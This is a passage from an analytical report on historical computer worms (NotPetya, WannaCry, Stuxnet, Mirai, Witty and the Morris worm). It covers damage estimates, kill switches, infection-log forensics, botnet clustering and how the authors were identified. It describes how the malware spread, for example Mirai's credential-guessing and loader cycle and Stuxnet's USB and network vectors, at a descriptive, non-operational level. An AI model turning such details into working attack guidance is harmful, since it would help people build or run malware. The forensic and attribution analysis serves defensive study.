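That minister said NotPetya had cost Ukraine 0.5 per cent of its annual output, or about $560 million. If this is roughly right, most of the financial damage fell outside Ukraine, the apparent target, even though Ukraine had about three-quarters of the infections. Halstead and Righetti caution that money is a poor measure of the harm, because a dollar lost in a poorer country usually hurts more. The number of infections is also very uncertain. Halstead and Righetti use about 670,000, based on one anonymous expert's estimate for Ukraine, while Microsoft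 counted fewer than 20,000.

They also estimate that a worst-case version of either NotPetya or WannaCry, spreading globally in 2017, could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion. They reach this by comparing several rough calculations:

| Method | Estimated damage |
|---|---|
| Assume the world lost the same share of output as Ukraine reportedly did | $408 billion |
| Assume 5 per cent of the world's computers needed replacing, as an official said of Ukraine | $25 billion |
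| Let WannaCry keep doubling for another 2 to 13 hours | $6 billion to over $3 trillion |
| Use the insurance market Lloyd's scenarios for a global ransomware worm | $85 billion to $193 billion |

The second figure seems to contain an error. Five per cent of two billion computers is 100 million, and at the report's assumed price of $500 each, replacing them would cost $50 billion. The correction doesn't change the overall estimate much, because Halstead and Righetti discounted the highest results rather than simply averaging them all. They reasoned that defenders would have disconnected and patched machines during a longer outbreak, and that a company that has already had to shut down loses less from each further infection. They settled on a figure near the lower end of the Lloyd's scenarios, and it is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

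### WannaCry's off switch

WannaCry came much closer than NotPetya to that worst case, but an oddity in its own code largely stopped it. Before encrypting a computer's files, the program tried to contact a gibberish web address, and it stopped if it got a response. Nobody owned the address when the outbreak began in May 2017. About seven hours later, with some 230,000 computers infected, a security researcher registered it for a small fee, and most new copies did no damage after that. Some still encrypted files because a firewall or internet provider blocked the address.

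It is unclear why WannaCry's authors included the check that acted as an off switch. Halstead and Righetti call the switch accidental, but mention that the worm's authors may have wanted more control over its spread. Marcus Hutchins, who discovered the switch, thinks the worm may have escaped before it was finished. If its authors did want an off switch, they presumably didn't mean to let a stranger buy it. The security company Kryptos Logic claimed that the switch prevented 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections. An unplanned feature can therefore make a worm much less harmful than its authors intended, just as a faulty copying check made Morris's worm more harmful than he intended.

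NotPetya had a similar feature, but it was much less useful to defenders. When NotPetya started, it checked the Windows folder for a file with its own name, minus the extension, and stopped if it found one. This may have been a simple way to avoid running twice on the same machine. Anyone could create the file, but CERT-EU pointed out that they had to do so in advance on every computer they wanted to protect.

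## What Stuxnet's infection logs showed about its escape

Stuxnet, like NotPetya, turned up on computers far from its apparent target. Each copy of the worm carried a log of the computers it had passed through, and the logs that researchers have traced point to a starting place outside the Natanz enrichment plant. This conflicts with the best-known explanation, which comes from American officials who told a reporter in 2012 that a programming error had let the worm escape from Natanz.

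### The officials' account

Citing the officials, Sanger (2012) reported in the *New York Times* article *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* that the United States and Israel had developed Stuxnet together in an operation called Olympic Games. In the summer of 2010, shortly after the attackers had sent a new version into Natanz, they realised that the worm had escaped. An error in the code had let it spread to an engineer's computer while that computer was connected to the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The engineer then left the plant and connected the computer to the internet. The worm did not detect that it was outside Natanz, and began copying itself around the world.

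Intelligence and military leaders had to explain this to President Obama and Vice President Biden. One of the leaders said, "We think there was a modification done by the Israelis", and did not know whether Americans had taken part. Biden blamed the Israelis too. Sanger added that it was unclear who had introduced the error.

This account comes from American, European and Israeli officials whom Sanger interviewed over 18 months, none of whom would be named because the operation was classified. Peterson (2012), in *NY Times Stuxnet Article*, found most of the story plausible but noted that it contained no named source, document or other hard evidence. The evidence about the escape is weaker still, because Sanger's sources were recalling what the briefers had told the president, and the briefers were reporting only a suspicion.

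Sanger's sources also had a motive to blame their partner. Ralph Langner, a German security researcher who had analysed Stuxnet, thought Sanger's article largely matched his own findings, but that its escape story made little sense. It sounded to him as though one of the sources was blaming somebody else for a side effect of a design feature.

The officials may also have got the order of events wrong. They told Sanger that another version of the worm disabled just under 1,000 centrifuges within a week of the White House meeting. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) found that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, months before the meeting. Iran could have lost that many twice, but it seems at least as likely that the officials misremembered.

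*Another Stuxnet Post* (Schneier, 2012) quotes a technical objection from Larry Constantine, who had helped design some of Siemens's tools for programming industrial controllers. He argued that the controllers that ran the centrifuges could not have infected an engineer's laptop, because they received only Stuxnet's payload, not the whole worm. A reader replied that the laptop might have caught the worm from the plant's local network. Constantine answered that engineers keep a laptop off all other networks while it is connected to a controller, though he conceded that he might have some details wrong.

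Even if he was right about that, the same laptop could have caught the worm an hour later from a USB stick, so his objection doesn't rule out the possibility that somebody carried Stuxnet out of Natanz. His claim that Stuxnet could not search the internet for victims is better supported, because the worm copied itself only over local networks and on removable drives.

### What each copy recorded

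Whenever Stuxnet infected a computer, it added an entry to a log inside the new copy, which also kept the entries from earlier infections. Symantec found that each entry held the time of infection, the computer's name, its version of Windows and the name of its domain, which is a group of computers that an organisation manages together. The 2010 versions also recorded the computer's network addresses.

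An invented example shows how investigators can use such a log. An attacker puts the worm on a laptop called ASH at an engineering firm on 3 March. On 9 March somebody takes a USB stick from ASH to a computer called BIRCH at a cement works, and the next day BIRCH infects CEDAR over the works' network. On 12 March another stick carries the worm from ASH to ELM, at a paint factory. An antivirus company later gets hold of just two copies:

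- The copy from CEDAR lists ASH (3 March), BIRCH (9 March) and CEDAR (10 March).
- The copy from ELM lists ASH (3 March) and ELM (12 March).

Both logs begin with ASH, so the worm reached the cement works and the paint factory from the same laptop, even though nobody has examined that laptop. The two copies also identify four infected computers, and in the same way a few thousand samples can document a much larger number of infections. A third copy with a different first entry would suggest a separate release.

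The log doesn't show who infected ASH or how. Its dates come from each computer's clock, so some may be wrong even if the entries are in the right order.

According to a February 2011 news story on The Yeshiva World, the log would have let Stuxnet's authors check whether they had reached their target. If that was its purpose, they expected the worm to travel through a series of computers they did not control, and wanted to know which ones.

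### Ten first infections

Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Iran Attack Launched From 10 Machines* reports that Symantec noticed the timestamps in Stuxnet's logs in November 2010 but had too few samples to learn much from them. Other antivirus companies then sent Symantec their copies, and by February 2011 it had 3,280 distinct samples of three versions of the worm. The logs in these samples recorded about 12,000 infections across 1,800 domains, all of which traced back to ten initial infections at five organisations with a presence in Iran.

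Symantec did not name the organisations. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014) identified them from a separate study of more than 2,000 files, mainly by working out which companies the domain names belonged to. The table uses Symantec's dates and Kaspersky's names.

| Version compiled | Organisation | First infection |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June 2009 | Foolad Technic | 23 June 2009 |
| 22 June 2009 | Behpajooh | 28 June 2009 |
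| 22 June 2009 | Neda Industrial Group | 7 July 2009 |
| 22 June 2009 | Control Gostar Jahed | 19 July 2009 |
| 1 March 2010 | Behpajooh | 23 March 2010 |
| 14 April 2010 | Foolad Technic | 26 April 2010 |
| 14 April 2010 | Probably Kala Electric | 11 May 2010 (three computers) |
| 14 April 2010 | Behpajooh | 13 May 2010 |

The attackers therefore released the worm in three waves, one for each version. They seem to have infected the same computer at Foolad Technic twice, so the ten infections involved at most nine computers. Kaspersky dates the infection at Control Gostar Jahed to 7 July, not 19 July, but this doesn't change the conclusion about where the worm started.

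The first four companies in the table worked in industrial automation. Kala Electric, if Kaspersky identified it correctly, was the main manufacturer of Iran's centrifuges. Zetter argues in *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon* that the attackers probably chose the companies hit in 2009 because they were contractors with some connection to Natanz, and their employees would unknowingly carry the worm to the plant's offline control computers. Langner, quoted in Schneier's *More on Stuxnet* (2013), similarly argued that contractors had weaker security than the plant and would sooner or later bring an infected laptop or USB stick to work there.

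On 22 July 2009, about a year before anyone discovered Stuxnet, an engineer at Neda, one of these companies, wrote on a Siemens forum that the company's computers were all showing the same error in their Siemens software. Moving files to a clean computer on a USB stick spread the problem, but using a CD or DVD did not. The engineer suspected a virus, but antivirus scans found nothing.

The logs help separate what the operators did from what the worm did by itself. The operators chose the five organisations and got the worm onto the first computers. If the clocks were right, the worm reached Foolad Technic about 12 hours after the operators compiled it. Kaspersky thought this was too quick for a USB stick to have travelled from the worm's authors to the company. Symantec inferred that somebody had plugged one infected stick into three computers at another organisation, probably Kala Electric.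 The worm then caused roughly 12,000 more infections without further orders, though people helped by moving USB sticks around.

### From an engineering firm to the world

Symantec attributed 69 per cent of the traced infections to the March 2010 version, which the attackers released only at Behpajooh, an engineering firm in Isfahan. The first computer it infected there may have been a laptop that joined the company's network only occasionally, since Kaspersky noticed that the computer's address changed on 29 March.

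On 24 April the worm moved from Behpajooh to a network that Kaspersky said probably belonged to Mobarakeh Steel Company, Iran's largest steelmaker. The steelworks had a huge number of computers and was linked to dozens of other businesses. By July, this branch of the infection had reached companies in Russia and Belarus.

Grooten (2014), in *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets*, reports that Liam O'Murchu of Symantec concluded from the logs that all the infections had originated outside Natanz. This contradicts the story that the attackers put a new version into the plant and it then broke out. If the worm had been released inside Natanz, its log would have started with a Natanz computer, and none of the logs from the traced infections did.

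However, the first entry alone can't show that the worm never came out of Natanz. In the invented example, if BIRCH had been at Natanz instead of the cement works, CEDAR's log would still begin with ASH, even though CEDAR had caught the worm from a computer at Natanz. Investigators therefore also have to check the middle of each chain. In the branch that led to the worldwide outbreak, Kaspersky found that the worm went straight from Behpajooh to the steelworks, so it didn't need to pass through Natanz. It could still have entered and left Natanz on another branch.

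The logs also suggest that the outbreak depended heavily on where the worm happened to land. The attackers released all three versions at Behpajooh, but those of June 2009 and April 2010 hardly spread from there. The April version was almost identical to the March one, so a difference in the code is unlikely to explain why the March version spread so much further. Symantec suggested that the March release might have started in a department with looser security, while Kaspersky emphasised its spread to the steelworks.

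Symantec also warned that gaps in its collection might be skewing its results. It had recovered particularly few samples of the June 2009 version, and the 12,000 infections it traced were only about an eighth of the roughly 100,000 infected computers it had counted. Symantec had not shown that the rest went back to the same few machines, although Dark Reading wrote that all of the more than 100,000 did.

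The samples came from antivirus companies, so computers without antivirus software were probably less likely to supply them. The isolated control computers at Natanz would have been among the least likely. So the collection could be missing a small outbreak that began inside the plant, though a large one would probably have left some trace among the 12,000 infections.

Outsiders have had little opportunity to check Symantec's analysis. Langner (2011), in *Matching Langner's Stuxnet analysis and Symantec's dossier update*, found its account of the early spread plausible but could not verify it without the data. Kaspersky's study is a better check because its researchers examined files directly, although they may have had many of the same files as Symantec.

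### Why the later versions spread further

The earliest known version of Stuxnet spread much less aggressively than later ones. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, describes this version, which somebody submitted to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007. It spread only through project files for Step 7, the Siemens software that engineers use to program industrial controllers. It infected any such files on the computer's disk and on any USB drive plugged into it. Opening an infected file in Step 7 on another computer would then infect that computer. Langner, in *To kill a centrifuge*, points out that the worm could not infect a computer without Step 7, which would have kept this version mostly among people who programmed controllers.

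The June 2009 version could also infect ordinary Windows computers. It used a Windows feature that automatically ran a program from a USB drive, and it copied itself across local networks through shared folders and flaws in Windows, including one in the printing system. It could also break into Siemens databases, because they all had the same built-in password. The March 2010 version replaced the automatic feature with a flaw in Windows shortcuts, which let the worm run when a user simply viewed the contents of an infected USB drive.

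A coding error could hardly have produced all these methods of spreading, so the worm's authors must have wanted it to spread more widely. They may have thought the earlier versions were not reaching enough computers. iTnews' *Stuxnet dissected* describes the June 2009 version as not "viral enough", and McDonald and colleagues inferred that version 0.5 had not fully met its authors' goals. Langner suggested that the attackers might have lost direct access to people who worked at the plant. He also noted that a worm that copied itself more freely could find secret nuclear sites the attackers did not know about.

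### The limits on copying and on sabotage

The authors did include some limits in the later versions:

- The worm deleted itself from a USB stick once the stick had infected three computers.
- An infected computer copied the worm to a USB stick only if the infection was less than 21 days old.
- The worm stopped infecting computers on 24 June 2012.

In *Stuxnet* (October 2010), Schneier wondered why the first two limits had not contained the worm, and whether the programmers had made a mistake or failed to switch a feature on. Symantec's later description suggests a simpler explanation, that the limits were never strict enough to contain it.

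The limit of three applied to each stick, so, like the Morris worm's copying rule, it did not cap the total number of infections. If each stick infects three computers and each of those infects one new stick, a single stick leads to 3 infections in the first round, 9 in the second, 27 in the third and 6,561 in the eighth. The 21-day rule would not have capped the total either if every newly infected computer started its own 21 days, as Symantec's wording suggests. Neither rule restricted copying over a network.

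The stop date did limit how long Stuxnet could spread, but it fell more than two years after its developers compiled the last known version. They may have used stop dates mainly to retire old versions. Version 0.5 was set to stop spreading on 4 July 2009, only 12 days after they compiled its replacement, though this could be a coincidence.

The limits on sabotage were much stricter, and NotPetya had no known equivalent. Albright and Stricker (2010), in *Stuxnet Worm Targets Automated Systems for Frequency Converters*, cite Symantec's finding that the later versions looked for motor-speed controllers from two manufacturers, one in Tehran and one in Finland. Version 0.5 attacked valves instead. Before acting, it checked the labels on the plant's equipment for sections numbered A21 to A28, with up to 164 centrifuges in each linked group, an arrangement that matched Natanz.

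Stuxnet's authors clearly knew how to make the program act only in a particular place, but they restricted the sabotage this way and not the copying, probably because a strict limit on copying would have defeated their purpose. To get from Behpajooh to Natanz, the worm had to infect contractors' computers that had nothing to do with centrifuges.

Stuxnet therefore seems unlikely to have spread because it "failed to recognize" that it had left Natanz, as Sanger's sources put it. Symantec lists the conditions the worm checked before copying itself to a USB drive, including the date, the free space and the number of files already on the drive. None of them concerned the computer's location. Stuxnet's developers could have programmed the worm to stop copying itself once it had found the centrifuges, but none of these analyses describes such an instruction, working or broken.

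### What the attackers planned, tolerated or got wrong

The attackers planned for the worm to spread by itself inside the contractors' networks and from there to the plant's offline computers.

The attackers probably tolerated infections at other companies. An infected computer that could reach the internet sent the command servers its name and domain, and reported whether it had the Siemens software. If the attackers read these reports in 2009, they could have seen the worm turning up in places they had not chosen. They then released a version that spread even more easily.

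The attackers could also have tried to remove the worm from infected computers. It contained a routine for uninstalling itself, and the command servers could send new programs to any infected computer that contacted them. Symantec saw no sign that the attackers had used the servers to send anything. This is only weak evidence that they never tried, because Symantec began monitoring the traffic on 20 July 2010, a month after the worm became public.

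Langner argues that the attackers had become less worried about discovery by the time they wrote the later versions, though he thinks it would be going too far to say they wanted to be discovered. They may have accepted some stray infections without expecting 100,000. A worm on that many computers was more likely to attract attention, and the attackers had gone to great lengths to hide the sabotage from the plant's staff.

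A mistake may also have contributed, but nobody has shown that it was a programming error. Kaspersky blamed "certain errors or design flaws" for the worm's spread beyond its targets without identifying any. Infosecurity Magazine's *Stuxnet Was First Aimed at Five Iranian Industrial Firms* cites a programming error as the cause of the jump from Behpajooh to the steelworks, but does not describe the error. For the Morris worm, by contrast, the MIT team could point to the faulty check.

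Stuxnet could have reached the steelworks without any fault in its code, because its authors had designed it to infect ordinary Windows computers through USB sticks and local networks. If they made a mistake, it was more likely one of judgement, as they may not have realised how many other businesses an infection at one small engineering firm could reach.

Part of the officials' story fits the logs. The attackers released new versions in the spring of 2010, and one spread much further than the version before it. An engineer's laptop may well have carried it, but the laptop probably belonged to a contractor in Isfahan. Somebody who heard this second-hand might easily have thought the worm escaped from Natanz, the site everyone at the White House was thinking about.

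The "modification" the briefers mentioned could likewise have been a deliberate change, such as the shortcut exploit, rather than a bug. This is speculation, but it would explain why Biden complained that the Israelis "went too far", which is an odd way to describe a programming error. If one government made the worm more contagious without the other's agreement, it could have accepted the risk of infections that came as an unwelcome surprise to the other. The logs can't settle this because they recorded which computers Stuxnet passed through, not who approved each version.

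## What network measurements showed about Mirai and its many operators

Mirai ran only in a device's working memory and vanished when the device restarted. Unlike Stuxnet, it kept no log of the computers it had passed through, so researchers had to reconstruct its spread mostly from internet traffic, decoys and the servers its operators used. They could tell when it started and roughly how big it grew, and could distinguish several botnets running the same program, but they had much more trouble working out who operated each one.

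### How Mirai spread

Mirai infected devices that still had a factory username and password, which on some models the owner could not change. Antonakakis and colleagues used the published source code to set out its cycle:

1. An infected device sends probes to random internet addresses, looking for devices that accept logins over Telnet, an old system for controlling a computer with typed commands.
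2. When a device answers, the infected one tries ten username and password pairs, picked at random from a list of 62.
3. If a pair works, it sends the new device's address and password to a report server.
4. A separate program called the loader logs in to the new device, checks what kind of system it has and installs the right version of Mirai.
5. The new copy deletes its own file, disguises its name and kills any rival malicious programs, including other versions of Mirai. It then starts its own search while waiting for orders.
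6. An operator chooses a target, and the command server passes the order to the infected devices, which flood the target with traffic.

Infected devices searched for new targets on their own. Installation was also automatic, but both installation and attacks depended on servers that somebody had to keep running. Paras Jha, one of Mirai's three creators, admitted in his *Plea Agreement* (2017) with the Justice Department that he had set up and maintained equipment Mirai needed, some of it at his family's home.

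Mirai's operators had more control over its spread than Morris had over his worm's, because they could have stopped new infections by switching off the loader. The infected cameras would have kept searching, but nothing would have installed Mirai on the devices they found. An operator who left the loader on for weeks was choosing to let the botnet grow, even if they didn't pick the devices it infected.

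### How the researchers watched it

The study by Antonakakis and colleagues covers 18 July 2016 to 28 February 2017. Its main instrument was a network telescope, a system that records any traffic sent to a block of unused internet addresses, in this case 4.7 million of them, or about one in 900 of all possible addresses. No ordinary computers use these addresses, so most of the traffic comes from mistakes or from programs searching for victims.

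Many programs scan the internet, so the researchers needed a way to recognise Mirai. Probes of the kind Mirai sent carry a sequence number, which a program normally picks at random from about 4.3 billion possibilities. Mirai instead used the address it was probing. The telescope recorded 116.2 billion packets (small units of data sent over a network) that matched this pattern, when only about 86 would be expected to match by chance.

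The pattern identified the program but not its operator, because later versions of Mirai kept it. The researchers therefore collected other kinds of evidence:

- **Decoy devices.** They set up computers that posed as vulnerable devices and saved whatever attackers tried to install. Together with copies from the internet company Akamai and a public malware collection, this gave them 1,028 distinct samples of Mirai.
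- **Domain records.** These recorded which internet addresses a domain name had pointed to, and how often customers of a large American internet provider had looked it up.
- **Attack orders.** Akamai ran a program that posed as an infected device, connected to the command servers and recorded about 64,000 orders. Many were repeats, and merging them left 15,194 separate attacks.

Akamai started recording orders sent to Mirai's infected machines on 27 September 2016, several days after the attack on Krebs on Security. To check whether Mirai was responsible for that attack, the researchers compared a sample of 12,847 attacking addresses with those seen searching for new victims, and about 96 per cent matched. For the October attack on Dyn, 71 per cent of about 107,000 addresses matched, so other machines may also have taken part.

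### How big it grew

On 1 August 2016, a single computer at an American hosting company scanned the internet for about two hours. About 40 minutes after it finished, infected devices began scanning too. There were 834 in the first minute, 11,000 within ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours. The fast start suggests that the first computer had already found many vulnerable devices for the loader to infect.

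At first, the number of Mirai infections doubled about every 75 minutes. Earlier worms had spread faster, with infections doubling every 37 minutes for Code Red in 2001 and every nine minutes for Blaster in 2003. Antonakakis and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for Mirai's slower growth, including the devices' limited bandwidth and a bottleneck in the loader, which was part of the operators' own equipment.

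The number of infected devices settled at 200,000 to 300,000 in September. It peaked at about 600,000 in late November, after a new version began exploiting a flaw in home routers. That version also caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom. By late February, the number had fallen to about 100,000.

Several operators were running Mirai by November, so the peak included devices outside the original botnet. According to Krebs on Security (2016), Mirai's author claimed on a forum that he had controlled up to 380,000 devices, and that the number had fallen to about 300,000 by the end of September. He had a reason to exaggerate because he had been advertising the botnet to customers, but the lower figure is close to the telescope estimate.

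Counting addresses would have greatly overstated Mirai's size. The telescope received Mirai probes from 55.4 million addresses, over 90 times the peak number of infected devices. Internet providers often move addresses from one customer to another, so a camera that gets a new address every day would be counted 30 times in a month.

The researchers counted only the addresses that were actively scanning at the start of each hour, so that a camera whose address changed would not be counted twice in the same hour. This method can undercount infected devices, because several devices on one home network usually share a single public address, and a device may stop scanning while it takes part in an attack.

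### How they separated the operators

Mirai samples contained the name or address of a command server. The researchers extracted 67 domain names and two IP addresses, then used the domain records to look for connections between them.

Suppose one sample contains the name apple.example, which pointed to server A in October. In the records, pear.example also pointed to server A, and later to server B. A third name, plum.example, pointed only to server B. All three names belong in one cluster, even though apple.example and plum.example never shared a server. If fig.example has no link to any of these names or servers, it goes in a different cluster.

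The researchers found 33 clusters that shared no infrastructure. The smallest was a single computer, and the largest had 112 domain names and 92 IP addresses. The researchers estimated the clusters' relative sizes from how often devices looked up each cluster's domain names, since infected devices did this to find their command server.

| Cluster | Best-known targets | Most lookups in one day |
|---|---|---|
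| 1 (the original botnet) | Krebs on Security, OVH | 58,335 |
| 2 | Lonestar Cell, a Liberian phone company | 36,378 |
| 6 | Dyn, gaming services | 61,440 |

These lookups came from one provider's customers, so they are not counts of infected devices worldwide. The link between cluster 1 and Krebs on Security is less direct than the other two links, because Akamai was not yet recording orders when that attack happened.

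Antonakakis and colleagues warn that they could not conclusively tie each cluster to a different operator, because one person could have rented two unconnected sets of servers. In Cloudflare's account, one of the study's co-authors concludes that there were fewer operators than clusters, partly because clusters 6, 15 and 26 all attacked the same Minecraft servers. Two criminals who used the same hosting company might also have ended up on the same server at different times, which would put them in one cluster.

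There is better evidence that at least some operators were rivals. Mirai attacks targeted 47 of the 484 command servers that issued the recorded orders. An operator would have little reason to attack a server he depended on. However, Cloudflare describes one frequent target as a known decoy, so some of these attacks may not be evidence of rivalry.

Cluster 2 shared no servers with the original botnet, so the researchers inferred that a different operator was using it to attack Lonestar. A few weeks after they published the study, a man on trial admitted that he had accepted $10,000 to attack the company. Cloudflare treats this as validation of the method. The confession is good evidence that the researchers were right about cluster 2, but it can't confirm that they separated the other clusters correctly.

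Even a perfectly accurate cluster would not always identify who wanted an attack. According to Jha's plea agreement, he and his partners also rented their botnet to other criminals, who used it against their own targets. Orders for those attacks could have come through the same servers as the partners' own.

### What publishing the code changed

An attack by Mirai pointed to its creators or their customers only until 30 September 2016, when Jha posted the source code under the name Anna-senpai.

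The release also made it harder to prove who had written Mirai. Krebs on Security noted the next day that malware writers often publish their code when investigators get close, so that they are not the only ones with a copy. Jha later admitted in his plea agreement that he posted the code "to create plausible deniability" in case the police found it on his or his partners' computers.

If the police had found the complete source code on a student's laptop in August, it would have been strong evidence that the student had helped write Mirai or knew somebody who had. In November, after the code's public release, the same discovery might only have meant that the student had downloaded it. To show authorship, the police would have needed something not in the release, such as early drafts or files that reliably dated from before it. Jha also securely erased the virtual machine (a simulated computer)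 he had used to run Mirai, which may have destroyed such evidence.

Between November 2016 and February 2017, the researchers found 48 new sets of usernames and passwords in samples from after the release. Comparing these sets showed how different versions had branched off from the published list. Two samples with the same unusual additions probably have a common source, but they may have different operators, because criminals can copy from one another.

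The amount of damage an operator caused did not indicate how well they could program either. Cluster 6, which attacked Dyn, had the most lookups of any cluster, but its samples showed no sign of further development. Cluster 23's samples kept gaining new passwords, yet it ranked only nineteenth of 33 by lookups.

WHYY's *Former Rutgers student, Pa. man plead guilty to creating web-crashing 'botnet'* reports that prosecutors did not believe Mirai's creators had carried out the Dyn attack, because the code was already public by then. The release alone shows only that someone else could have carried it out, since the creators could have kept using their own program. The separate command servers make another operator more likely, though the creators could have rented new ones.

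### Tracing Witty to its first machine

Researchers got closer to the source of Witty, a much smaller worm that began spreading on 19 March 2004. *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) describes how it exploited a flaw in firewalls and other security products from Internet Security Systems (ISS). It infected about 12,000 computers in 75 minutes and overwrote random parts of their disks.

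Witty fitted into a single packet and needed no loader, so each packet that reached a telescope was a complete attempt to infect a computer. Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005), in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, used two telescopes, each covering one in 256 of all internet addresses. Witty chose its targets with a predictable random number generator, so the researchers could calculate many of the packets that the telescopes had missed.

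The generator made each new number by multiplying the last one by 214,013, adding 2,531,011, dividing by 2³² (about 4.3 billion) and keeping the remainder. A toy version might multiply by 5, add 3, divide by 16 and keep the remainder. Starting from 7, it would produce 6, 1, 8, 11 and 10. Anyone who knows the rule and sees the 8 can work out that 11 comes next and that 1 came before.

Witty's packets showed only parts of these numbers. The worm built each target address from the first halves of two consecutive numbers, and used the first half of a third to choose a port. The researchers tried all 65,536 possible second halves of the first number. Only one produced the other two halves correctly, so they could work out from a single packet where the generator was in its sequence.

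After every 20,000 packets, Witty picked a disk at random and tried to open it. If the disk existed, the worm overwrote part of it and broke the sequence by restarting the generator from a new number, the time in milliseconds since the computer had last started up. The researchers could narrow down each new starting number but often had hundreds or thousands of candidates left. They chose among these by relying on the clock's steady advance. If a computer restarted the generator twice, a minute apart, the second starting number had to be about 60,000 higher than the first. With enough restarts, only one set of candidates fitted.

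The researchers could now list every packet that such a computer had sent. When the network telescope first detected a new victim, they checked which infected computers had sent a packet to its address in the previous ten seconds. There was only about a 1 per cent chance that two had done so, so a match probably identified the computer that had infected it. They left a full record of which computer infected which to later work.

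One machine did not follow Witty's number sequence. The first half of every address it targeted was the same as the second half, as in 10.20.10.20, and its packets were all the same size, whereas Witty's varied. It appeared very near the start of the outbreak but not before. Kumar and colleagues concluded that it was running a separate program for launching the worm and was very likely the machine the attacker used to release it. They gave the police its address, which belonged to a European internet provider.

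The reconstruction depended on two pieces of luck. The attacker had left the launching program running by mistake, and the worm used a simple random number generator. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger generator could have made it much harder.

The reconstruction also helped to reveal faults in the telescopes. One received so much traffic that its connection filled up and it lost nearly 30 per cent of the packets. A telescope's position on the internet also affects what it records, and even after the researchers corrected for lost packets, the two telescopes gave noticeably different estimates of how fast many infected computers were sending them.

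### The dispute over Witty's targets

It was much harder to tell what Witty's author wanted. Kumar and colleagues noticed 135 infected computers at an American military site, 110 of which appeared within ten seconds of the outbreak. Random searching should not have found so many so quickly, so they concluded that the attacker had started with a list of vulnerable computers there. They speculated that only somebody with inside knowledge of ISS would have had such a list.

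Errata Security's *Witty Worm* (2014) accepts their identification of the first machine but rejects the list. Some of the vulnerable products monitored traffic for whole networks, so a packet sent to any computer on those networks could infect them. A device watching 16 million addresses is 16 million times as likely to encounter a random packet as one watching only its own. The Army used many such devices, so Witty could have reached them almost at once by chance.

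Kumar and colleagues considered this explanation but rejected it, because many of the military computers seemed to have started spreading Witty before any packet had reached the computers' own block of about 65,000 addresses. But Errata Security says the Army managed monitoring devices at many bases through addresses assigned to one base, Fort Huachuca in Arizona. If so, the researchers may have checked the wrong addresses, because a device could have caught the worm from traffic on a network elsewhere.

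Errata Security also found direct evidence in the packets. The launching program sent packets of 647 bytes, but Witty's packets were at least 768 bytes. Each computer infected by the launching program filled the 121-byte gap with whatever was in its memory, and later copies passed this filler on. A hundred original victims should have left about a hundred different fillers, but Errata Security found two.

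The attacker could in principle have faked the filler, and Errata Security lacked some of the Army records needed to rule this out. But two chance infections explain the fast start without a secret list. They also remove much of the reason for suspecting an ISS insider, though Kumar and colleagues thought the worm's rapid construction was also evidence of one.

### From targets and addresses to people

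The orders sent to Mirai's botnets were better evidence of purpose than the pattern of infections, because someone had chosen which targets to attack. On the day of the Dyn attack, Antonakakis and colleagues saw orders to attack Dyn and PlayStation addresses together. All of the addresses were connected with the servers that helped players' machines find PlayStation's network. The researchers inferred that the attacker was probably after gaming services, which fits the later guilty plea. But the orders don't show whether the attacker knew that Dyn's other customers would lose service too.

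The researchers counted 616 attacks on Lonestar, more than on any other victim. A grudge, an extortion attempt or a political campaign might have looked much the same. Only the confession revealed that another Liberian internet provider had paid for the attacks.

Tracing an outbreak to its first machine doesn't identify the culprit either. Mirai's first scan came from a hosting company's computer, and Witty's launching program ran on a machine at a retail internet provider. Each company might have had records of the customer using the address, but that customer could have been another victim. Kumar and colleagues point out that attackers can hide by working through a chain of computers they have broken into. In Mirai's case, the journalist Brian Krebs publicly named Jha in January 2017, after what Cloudflare describes as hundreds of hours of investigation.

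## How the people behind the worms were identified, and what they said they intended

Code and network traffic led investigators to a server, a first infected machine or a style of programming. They needed friends who talked, old messages, seized files and confessions to identify a person. This evidence also concerns what the makers intended, but most of them explained themselves only after the damage, when they were facing prison.

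### How Morris's friends gave him away

On the night of 2 November 1988, Morris saw that his worm was out of control and telephoned two friends at Harvard, Andrew Sudduth and Paul Graham. *Virus Inquiry Hears Vital Harvard Testimony* (The Harvard Crimson, 1988) reports that both later testified to a grand jury about that night. At 3.34 am Sudduth used a made-up address to send a warning to a mailing list for network specialists. Spafford records that the warning gave three short instructions for stopping the worm and ended with the hope that it was all a hoax.

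Hardly anyone saw the warning in time. Sudduth said at the trial that it took two days to appear because he had sent it by a route that hid his identity and was already backed up with mail (European Stars and Stripes, 1990). eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* (2001) attributes the delay to a gateway between networks, which an administrator had closed to slow the worm. Both explanations may be true.

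A call to the *New York Times* helped identify Morris. In the paper's early coverage, reprinted in the hacker magazine Phrack, an anonymous associate of the programmer said that a small mistake had made the program multiply hundreds of times faster than planned. The caller would not name the programmer but accidentally revealed his initials, RTM, according to the FBI's *The Morris Worm* (2018). On the evening of 4 November, the reporter John Markoff told Spafford that he had identified the author and confirmed the name with at least two independent sources. The paper named Morris the next morning.

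Federal officials told Spafford that they had statements from several people Morris had talked to about the worm, records of early versions running on Cornell's computers, and copies of the code from his account. Exabeam's *Morris Worm*, citing the *Washington Post*, adds that an automatic backup of his files contained an early version with extensive comments on his plans. Drafts in Morris's account from before the outbreak were strong evidence that he had written the worm, because nobody had published its source code, whereas Jha later published Mirai's.

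### What Cornell concluded and what Morris told the jury

Cornell first heard of Morris's involvement when the *Washington Post* called the university's news service. Cornell appointed a commission, led by its vice president for information technologies, to find out what he had done and why. *A nice summary of the Cornell report* (Comer, 1989) gives the university newspaper's account of the findings. The commission interviewed staff and students and examined Morris's files and telephone records, but Morris, on his lawyer's advice, declined to speak to it.

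The Cornell commission concluded that Morris had worked alone. He probably meant the worm to spread widely but not to destroy data, and the commission found no evidence that he intended it to copy itself uncontrollably. It still accused him of "reckless disregard" for the probable consequences. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Cornell Report Reviews Morris Computer Virus*, the commission thought he clearly should have known that the worm would multiply uncontrollably.

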